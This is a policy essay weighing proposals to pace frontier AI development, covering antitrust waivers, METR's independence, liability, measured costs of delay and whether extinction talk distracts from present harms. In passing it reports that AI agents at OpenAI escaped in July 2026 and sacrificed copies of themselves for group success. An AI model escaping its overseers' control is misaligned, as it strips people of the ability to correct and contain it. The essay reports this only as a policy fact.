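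Sacks accused the companies of pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". But the legal obstacle is real. He told the two leaders that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that a week later four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

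He has a stronger case that granting a waiver would be dangerous. Companies allowed to discuss how fast each will develop AI could also discuss prices, or which newcomers to worry about. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest firms. PYMNTS describes Amodei's request as narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption that AI companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad. The scope matters because a waiver for sharing test results would be easy to defend, but one that also let developers privately agree on a common speed limit would allow them to form a cartel.

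Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, also opposes an exemption, though she wants more regulation than Sacks does. In *Slippery slop*, she says that Amodei proposed letting the companies police themselves. That omits the regulation he asked for in the same essay, but it fairly describes the White House accord that followed. She would prefer mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, likewise accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to letting the leading company decide how fast the whole industry moves.

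Congress could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself. Companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring, so they wouldn't need a waiver, and antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for a statute. Amodei's November outline moves in this direction. The limit could still favour the leading companies too much, but they would have to argue for it in public.

### METR's independence

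Without embedded evaluators, outsiders could not tell whether a company was keeping its word. Amodei's example was METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that the access still falls short of what Amodei promised, because the company has trade secrets to protect.

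Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and it does have ties to both. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which took grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed largely by Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* wrongly says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first big funding round, which Jaan Tallinn led. METR says that AI companies do not pay it for evaluations, though it has accepted free computing credits and access to models. In 2024 it announced a grant of about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a group of donors organised by TED.

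METR's work is better evidence of its independence from Anthropic than its connections are, though it isn't conclusive. In August 2026 METR investigated the July accident at OpenAI. According to The New Indian Express's summary, the findings described agents that sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed. The findings embarrassed OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and Amodei cited them in his case for pacing, but they are no evidence of how strict METR would be with Anthropic.

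Sacks also objected to letting the same evaluators police Anthropic's competitors. Testing for bias would require comparing METR's findings on Anthropic with its findings on Meta or xAI, using the same access and standards. Anthropic's June suggestion of assigning evaluators at random would help if evaluators other than METR were available.

### Whether liability would do better

Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that they needed "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". But under Anthropic's June framework, a developer that complied with federal rules would get no immunity and no presumption in its favour in court. In November Amodei repeated that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every safety rule. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* complains that Amodei's September essay ignored product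 liability, but Anthropic had already covered the subject in June.

Khan argues that a developer whose model enables a serious cyberattack could face enormous claims, which gives it a reason to be careful without a regulator having to guess in advance which precautions matter. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024, when it asked California to rely more on punishing harm than on policing developers' plans. Khan notes that plaintiffs have already brought many such cases against AI companies and that several judges have let them proceed.

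Liability weakens as the harm grows, because no company can pay more than it owns. A developer worth around $2 trillion, as investors expected Anthropic to be, could in principle compensate the victims of a $300 billion attack. A start-up with $50 million could pay for only one six-thousandth of the damage, so relying on liability alone would give the poorest developers the least reason to be careful. After an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* concludes that only regulation beforehand can deal with such harms. Amodei supports both liability and regulation, which is easier to defend than either side's caricature of his position.

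### Signs of self-interest and sincerity

Motives are hard to observe, but a company that mainly wants protection should behave differently from one that mainly fears its own product.

| Sign of sincerity | What the record shows | Why it is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts costs before a law requires them | OpenAI paused some training; Anthropic delayed a run and let in evaluators | The delays were short, and safer products also sell better |
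| Keeps asking when the rule becomes likely | OpenAI dropped licensing; Anthropic has asked for testing since 2023 | Anthropic helped to soften SB 1047, and new evidence can honestly change minds |
| Asks for the same thing in private | Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than its public proposal | A draft may reflect what Congress would accept |
| Exempts small rivals | SB 53 and the June proposal do | Incumbents may worry more about Meta and Chinese developers, which the plans would restrain |
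| Keeps its own liability | Anthropic's proposals do | Courts have not yet shown how much AI developers will have to pay |

OpenAI has been the least consistent of these companies. Anthropic has been more consistent. Its draft bill is the strongest evidence against Anthropic, but the draft suggests that the company wants lighter rules than it defends in public. None of these episodes shows a company winning a strict rule that then kept a rival out.

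The support of rival chief executives is evidence of almost nothing about their motives, because they would endorse pacing whether they were all afraid or all expected to profit from a slower race. Anthropic's listing is no more helpful, because warnings of catastrophe may frighten investors or persuade them that the product is immensely powerful. The company's spending plans give it a clearer reason to dislike delay. It had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years, about 80% of which it could not cancel, so every idle month would be expensive.

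Anthropic's trial of the 14-day wait should be more informative. If Anthropic extends the wait towards 60 days while OpenAI does not, it will be accepting a commercial disadvantage for its principles. If it drops the wait once a competitor gets ahead, Sacks will have a better argument than any he has made so far, although Amodei could reply that this kind of competitive pressure is why he wanted a law.

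## What delay has cost in practice

The lost-benefits objection is about what people other than the developer lose when a developer waits, which is separate from any customers the developer may lose to a rival. Few people have measured those wider losses. The best evidence comes from Italy, where a regulator's order cut off a popular AI product overnight for reasons unrelated to the economy.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

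On 31 March 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. Hardly anyone had expected the order, so researchers could compare Italians with people in nearby countries who still had the chatbot.

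The earliest study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported the most dramatic result. It followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by about half, from roughly 2.4% to 1.2%, for two working days and then recovered. Three other measures of their activity showed no significant change, nor did any measure for programmers who listed no organisation.

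A year later the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They studied over 36,000 users for four working days on either side of the ban and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers became 8% to 9% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. One explanation is that the ChatGPT of early 2023 often wrote code with faults that beginners couldn't spot.

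Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Beyond Code*. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole ban. Italian output fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Novices' output fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. Programmers also took up fewer new programming languages, though the evidence for that is weaker.

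Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Kreitmeir and Raschky's short window. That can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a drop of about 8% in the first week alone, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. The two teams also used different comparison countries and defined novices differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a programmer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each one did. A loss of a few percent seems plausible, but the exact figure is uncertain. The average Italian in the larger study made about six contributions a week, so a 6.4% fall over four weeks means one or two fewer contributions each.

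The ban probably did less harm than a complete one would have, because people could work around it. Italians' Google searches about VPNs, services that disguise a user's location, jumped on the first working day of the ban and subsided over the next three. Use of a harder-to-block version of Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9% that week. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available.

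Investors reacted much more strongly than programmers did. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed companies. Lost work can't explain a gap that large, because a company worth 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.5% of its value if it made no profit for four weeks. The shares also did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had lost confidence in how Italy would treat AI in the long run. If so, most of the cost came from unpredictability, which a rule announced well in advance might avoid.

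Smaller and newer companies suffered more, while the Italian market as a whole didn't move significantly. This partly supports the entrenchment objection, because a ban on a cheap tool may protect large companies from rivals that would have used it to catch up. The peer-reviewed successor, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts. Analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate.

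### Waiting for safer self-driving cars

Italy's ban ended before anyone could see its long-run effects, but researchers had already tried to calculate the long-run harm of delaying self-driving cars. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* summarises a 2017 study in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared 500 scenarios for introducing the cars. One policy allowed them on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, while stricter policies waited until they were 75% or 90% safer.

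RAND found that, across its scenarios, waiting left the long-run number of deaths about the same at best and raised it by more than half a million at worst.

Much of that result follows from assuming that automated cars improve faster once they are on the road. Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year and automated cars take over a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 400 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600. The early cars therefore matter mostly because using them leads to better ones sooner. The model also depends on a regulator being able to tell when a car is 10% safer, which is hard to establish from events as rare as deaths.

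*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless taxis. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. By those measures Waymo has passed RAND's 75% standard, and the 90% standard for pedestrian and intersection crashes. But RAND counted deaths, and human drivers would have caused fewer than one on average over that distance, too few for a useful comparison.

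The company's newer figures cover more than 220 million miles through March 2026. EVwire reports 45 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 48. There were also 707 fewer crashes with any injury, or about 3.2 fewer per million miles.

Based on these figures, if a city delays for a year a driverless fleet that would have driven a million miles a week, it will have about 170 more injury crashes, 11 of them serious. This estimate assumes that each driverless mile replaces a human-driven one, although taxis also drive around empty. The number also depends on the city. In older figures from Waymo, the difference in serious crashes per mile was about four times as large in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

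This is probably the best measured case of lost benefits from restricting AI, but it concerns one company's narrow product with a long record. Waymo also followed neither of RAND's policies. It tested with human drivers on board and then expanded city by city, so it learned from use while exposing few people to risk. Other companies' records are harder to judge. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that they must report their crashes but not the miles they drive. Requiring them to report miles would cause no delay and would let regulators see which other cars were safe enough to allow.

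### Products that reached Europe late

Chatbots and AI features have often arrived in the EU months after their release elsewhere. Companies tend to blame the law, but they also have commercial reasons to start with their largest or easiest markets.

| Product | Wait in the EU | Legal cause | Commercial cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | About 16 weeks after its US and British launch in March 2023 | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information, and Google postponed | The European launch came with support for over 40 languages |
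| Anthropic's Claude app | About ten months after its US and British launch in July 2023 | No known order from a regulator | Anthropic was a small company expanding country by country |
| Meta AI | About 18 months after its US launch in September 2023 | Ireland's regulator asked Meta in June 2024 to pause training on Europeans' posts | For the first seven months Meta offered it mainly in the United States |
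| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | About five months after its US launch in October 2024 | Apple cited the EU's competition rules for large platforms | French, German, Italian and Spanish versions arrived at the same time as the EU launch |

The two causes are easiest to separate in Apple's case. Mac users in the EU could turn on Apple Intelligence in American English in October 2024, but iPhone users there could not. The competition rules covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. The law, or Apple's response to it, therefore probably explains the delay for iPhone users who were happy to use English, though those who wanted Italian would have had to wait anyway.

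Nobody seems to have measured what Europeans lost through these delays. The loss was probably small where they had a close substitute, as in the summer of 2023, when they could use ChatGPT but not Bard. The four delays came from privacy and competition rules, not from a law on frontier safety, and all four products had arrived before the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began. The cases are therefore better evidence that uncertain legal requirements delay consumer products than that safety testing would delay them.

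### Slowing new models and slowing the use of existing ones

All of the delays so far held back the use of existing AI. Pacing would slow the training of stronger frontier models and leave people free to use the current ones, so the benefits lost would be different.

Slowing the development of stronger AI models would delay some medical benefits more than others. In October 2026, according to *Becker's Hospital Review*, Utah began a pilot in which an AI made by Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions, and oversight loosens after that. How quickly patients benefit depends on permission and on the pilot's results, so a limit on training stronger models would make little difference to them. But in November OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its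 newest general-purpose models could design proteins that bind to chosen targets. In laboratory tests, about 11% of the designs bound to their targets. A pacing rule that delayed those models by three months would have delayed this work too, though specialised biology models can already design proteins. Any resulting drug would still need years of trials and approval.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to a September 2026 description of their work by MIT Sloan. Something other than model capability seems to be limiting the software that reaches users. If people are slow to test, release and adopt what programmers already produce, a stronger coding model may add less than its test scores suggest.

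Companies have similar bottlenecks. Slashdot's summary, *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, reports that 45% of large firms but only 24% of small ones had deployed AI. Each additional percentage point of spending on staff training increased AI's effect on productivity by 5.9%. Firms could achieve those gains with today's models during a pause in frontier development.

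Some benefits require better models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which the research group gave six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Holding back frontier models would also eventually affect people who are content with today's capabilities, because developers often distil cheap models from expensive ones.

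### What a 60 to 90 day wait would cost

Amodei proposes that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in its research. Customers could use the model during the wait, so the public would lose out only because the model's successor would arrive later.

That delay is shorter than the wait, because researchers keep working with the old model. If the new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast, then in a 90-day wait they do what would have taken 60 days with it, so they lose 30 days. In a 60-day wait they lose 20. In general, they lose *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days in a wait of *W* days, where *s* is the speed-up. With a threefold speed-up, the loss would be 40 to 60 days. The loss is greatest when AI is doing most of the research, which is also when Amodei thinks the wait is most needed.

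The losses add up if every new model triggers another wait. With a 1.5-fold speed-up and a 90-day wait each time, the sixth successor would arrive 180 days late.

Such a delay can be expressed in price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate is 75-fold a year just after a capability first appears and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

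Suppose a capability starts at the same price whenever it arrives and then gets cheaper at a steady rate. If its arrival is delayed by some number of days, customers on any date after it arrives pay what they would otherwise have paid that many days earlier. The table shows how much more they pay.

| Yearly fall in price | 20 days late | 30 days late | 60 days late | 90 days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
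| 5-fold | 9% | 14% | 30% | 49% |
| 13-fold | 15% | 23% | 52% | 88% |
| 75-fold | 27% | 43% | 103% | 190% |

If prices fall at Epoch AI's average rate and the speed-up is 1.5-fold, Amodei's wait would make the successor's abilities 15% to 23% more expensive on any given date. A rule that kept the model from everyone for 60 to 90 days would make them 52% to 88% more expensive. Customers would always be behind the prices they would have had without the delay, but only by weeks.

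These percentages measure changes in price, not lost welfare. In Roodman and Bye's example, the cost of answering a science question at a fixed standard fell to 0.04 cents, and an 88% increase would take it to about 0.075 cents, which hardly anyone would notice. But a hospital that had to wait 90 days for a life-saving capability could lose far more than one would infer from the price change. Prices also depend on how much investors are willing to subsidise AI companies, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to finished work. An estimate of welfare would have to account for what people did with the capability, including any harm, and put a value on the lives at stake, as Bostrom's model does.

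### When an accident causes the delay

The lost-benefits objection compares a precaution with uninterrupted progress. But accidents also interrupt progress, sometimes for much longer than the precaution would have.

An accident has already interrupted driverless taxi service once. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging, and Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo kept expanding, so the accident ended Cruise's service without stopping the industry.

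In 2008 engineers at the company that ran Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit it. The company did not build higher defences, and in March 2011 a wave of about that height caused three reactors to melt down. By May 2012 Japan had shut down all its reactors, and more than a decade later most had not restarted. A parliamentary commission called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the company, its regulators and the government. That collusion resembles the capture through weaker rules that Carpenter and Moss describe.

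Critics of precaution can also cite the Fukushima accident. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that Japan's nuclear shutdown raised electricity prices, which led people to heat their homes less and so caused more deaths than the accident. But Japan took this expensive precaution in alarm after the accident, and a better sea defence beforehand might have made it unnecessary.

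Whether a wait would save time in AI depends on how long an accident would halt development. Suppose the wait makes each new model 30 days late and a serious accident would stop the industry for two years. Counting only time, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such an accident by about four percentage points per model. Counting the accident's damage too would lower that figure. But if developers resumed work after two months, the wait would have to cut the chance by 50 percentage points to make up for the delay. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents escaped in July 2026, but no AI accident has yet been serious enough to show how long a wider halt would last.

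## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The distraction claim is about the effect of talking about extinction, so unlike the lost-benefits objection, it applies even if governments never adopt a precaution. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

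Talk of extinction might change what the public worries about, what journalists cover, what researchers study, what funders support, or what legislators spend time on. It could distract one of these groups without distracting the others, so the claim needs separate evidence for each.

### What the public worries about

The best evidence is about public concern. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

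One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real ones, rewritten by ChatGPT in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential or immediate harm. In the later studies, they also judged how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

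The table shows how the extinction headlines changed those ratings. The adjusted p-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce such a result, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for 0.05 or less.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
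| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm also rose, though only one rise was statistically significant. The seventh, from the second study, fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed significance. That fall was probably due to chance, because the third study was larger, had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, and found no fall. Participants in the third study thought AI was more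 likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whichever headlines they had read.

Participants read five headlines once, so the experiments can't show whether the effects would fade or build up over three years of following the news. The control group read nothing, so the extinction headlines never took the place of a story about bias. A rating scale also lets people report more worry about every risk at once, whereas the distraction claim is about limited resources, such as front-page space. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes, which would be a closer test, but they based their published conclusion on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put that conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less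 alert to present ones. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treats the effects on funding and regulation as open questions.

The public may not worry enough about extinction for it to displace much else. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group and jobs and children were the strongest. The centre therefore wants campaigners to use everyday worries to build support for regulating AI, a strategy that would give present harms more attention.

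### What journalists cover

Extinction takes up a small share of news about AI's dangers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to classify 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, all of which mentioned a negative effect of AI. Societal risks such as job losses and political deception appeared in 50.6% of them, legal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy in 32.9%, and existential risks in 7.2%. Of the present harms compared, only environmental harm, at 1.9%, got less coverage than extinction.

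*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, found that 20% of the American articles covered failures and limits of AI systems. Within that category, right-leaning outlets emphasised extinction, while left-leaning outlets emphasised chatbots with weak safeguards.

These shares can't show what journalists would have written if nobody had mentioned extinction. Both samples also end in October 2024, before the arguments over pacing, and leave out articles behind paywalls.

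In 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people who worry about extinction, used Google searches to test whether their warnings drew attention away from present harms. After the warnings reached the front pages that spring, searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright rose, while searches for autonomous weapons fell. He then estimated how searches about existential risk affected other searches, allowing for general interest in AI, and found that most of the effects were close to zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, but searches for Emily Bender, who had co-written the critical reply to the pause letter, rose by 0.4. Grunewald calls this weak evidence, since other events could have affected both kinds of search.

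### Where the research money goes

Grunewald also checked grants to groups that work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, months after the extinction warnings, Ford gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's annual support for the research institute Timnit Gebru founded rose by about two-thirds.

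In 2025 ten foundations pledged a larger sum, $500 million over five years, for work on AI's effects on jobs, democracy, education and the arts, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The pledge averages $100 million a year, but the money has been slow to arrive. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, from 2026, says another $10 million will be awarded through an open call. Funding for present harms has clearly grown, though it might have grown faster without talk of extinction.

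Data on research topics support the distraction claim more strongly. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly studied alignment (making models behave as intended) and testing, while their work on bias declined. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion.

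But the figure for universities was only 6%, and Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for the companies' neglect. Alignment research is also a poor measure of concern about extinction, because the same techniques make today's chatbots more useful and less offensive.

At the main AI conferences, present harms seem to compete for attention mostly with one another. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) found in *Brainrot* that the leading safety topics from 2022 to 2025 were false information and discrimination. In 2025 only ten of about 18,000 papers concerned damage to users' thinking or mental health, and the search found none on the loss of skills. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers favour harms that are easy to detect, that existing law covers, or that companies want to fix.

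### What legislators spend their time on

American states produce most of the country's AI legislation, and little of it is about catastrophe. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) sorted 210 bills from 2025 that could affect private companies. Of these, 5.4% were on AI safety and 2.9% on frontier models, compared with 11.7% on automated decisions with serious consequences for people, 9.6% on employment and 8.8% on health.

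State legislators have also considered and passed more AI bills overall. By the broader count in MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, states introduced 635 and enacted 99 in 2024, and introduced 1,208 and enacted 145 in 2025. In 2026, the year Illinois passed its frontier law, states introduced close to 100 bills on chatbots and enacted at least a dozen, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) from Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also reports growing interest in health systems and in prices set by algorithms.

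In 2025, California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risk, but no state passed a new law like Colorado's of 2024, which covers AI used in important decisions about people. This looks like distraction, but Gluck and colleagues attribute it to opposition from industry and free-market groups, which argued that such laws threatened innovation, not that legislators should worry about extinction instead.

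However, a count of bills doesn't measure how much time legislators spend on them. One bitterly contested bill, such as SB 1047, may take more time than a dozen uncontroversial ones, and nobody seems to have compared the hearings or staff time.

Evidence from national governments is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered the most advanced models, but also bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. President Trump later revoked it, which removed both kinds of protection. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risk covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy and civil rights. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. Grunewald accepts that the summit is some evidence of distraction.

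Arvind Narayanan, who with Sayash Kapoor opposes basing policy on extinction forecasts, once accepted the distraction argument but said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thinks that since Biden's order, campaigners on extinction and on present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

### The argument on paper

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from press coverage and blog posts. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects, and together these distract from present harms:

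- Hype about AI grows, and so does investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
- Political leaders aim legislation at future AI.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in AI policy because they already have power and resources, and tobacco and energy executives used their prominence to play risks down. Companies also respond to present harms that hurt their brands, as Google did in 2024 when it withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes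 in the same month he vetoed SB 1047.

They add that even if all four effects were real, attention to extinction could still increase attention to other dangers.

These are good replies to the argument as they state it, but a critic needs only one of the four effects, and some of the evidence is dated. The White House accord that followed Amodei's warning in September 2026 looks a lot like executives dominating policy and ending up with self-regulation, though nobody has shown that it displaced a law on bias or privacy. Swoboda and colleagues are not entirely neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

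### When companies choose the subject

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is more convincing about companies than about the public. A company can direct officials toward the risks it is best equipped to measure, and the policy experts interviewed in early 2024 named agenda-setting more often than any other kind of industry influence.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how safety research can help a company avoid binding rules. Developers promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has become dangerous, and present those tests as rigorous. When legislators propose to make such promises binding, the developers reply that the science of testing is too young. Amodei made that argument about SB 1047 in 2024, calling the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Officials then pay for more research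 on testing, which makes the voluntary promises look more credible and a law seem less urgent.

Yew and Judge also give examples of companies using protective technology to escape oversight. Privacy laws often require a company to get consent before it uses personal data. A company that trains on synthetic data, which another model has generated, can argue that the data describe no real person, so it needs nobody's consent. Google told the EU that prioritizing privacy-enhancing technology would make it hard to give regulators the direct access to datasets that a draft of the AI Act required.

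Yew and Judge mostly show how companies could use these technologies against regulation, and they give less evidence of how often this has worked. They don't claim that the technologies fail to protect people. Their examples of companies escaping existing law also rely on the language of privacy and fairness, not extinction, so they are a reason to distrust any protective language a company chooses. The state frontier laws have also made the voluntary safety promises binding, although Yew and Judge feared that the promises would prevent binding rules. Critics can still object that each company writes its own framework and that the laws cover catastrophes but not bias.

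The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* cites the government's 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that officials were deferring to the industry's expertise. But it also notes that the industry opposed SB 1047. That opposition is hard to explain if companies wanted talk of extinction to distract legislators from present harms, because a narrow bill about catastrophe would have suited them.

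### Shared tools and a real conflict

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the stronger claim that AI's present harms to society and politics can worsen existential risks, including ones that have nothing to do with AI. If so, reducing present harms also helps guard against extinction.

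Many of the same tools work for both extinction risks and present harms. Outside evaluators with access to a model can test whether it helps people make weapons and whether it treats loan applicants unfairly. An office that collects incident reports can record a cyberattack or a case in which a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself, and courts can hold a developer liable for either.

Rules written for catastrophic risks can also cover present harms, but only if legislators draft them broadly enough. California's SB 53 requires reports of incidents connected with catastrophic danger, so a company would not have to report a hiring tool that rejected older applicants. Extending the requirement to such cases would cost the state less than creating a separate reporting system, but it would also apply to many smaller companies that the law now exempts.

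Swoboda and colleagues concede that extinction risk and present harms sometimes compete for resources. Removing biased and toxic material from training data helps with present harms, but on some accounts of how AI could cause extinction, it would do nothing to reduce that risk.

A bigger budget would do less to settle the conflict over open-weight models. People who worry about bias and corporate power often want developers to publish a model's weights, so that anyone can inspect the model and no company controls it. People who worry about biological weapons want the weights of the most capable models kept private, because nobody can recall them after release. A regulator could require developers to give approved researchers access to private weights. The researchers could then look for bias, but the company would still control the model.

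## Designing precautions that stay cheap and revisable

Most objections to early precautions are about rules that cost a lot or outlast the danger. Lawyers and policy researchers have proposed several designs that might avoid both problems, and governments and companies have begun to try some of them.

### Disclosure first, binding rules later

Anthropic says that between 2023 and 2026 it followed a sequence that begins with transparency rules. Researchers and officials use what developers disclose to learn which dangers are real, and legislators then write binding rules for those dangers alone. Amodei describes the early measures as a way to "preserve optionality", and admits that they "are not enough".

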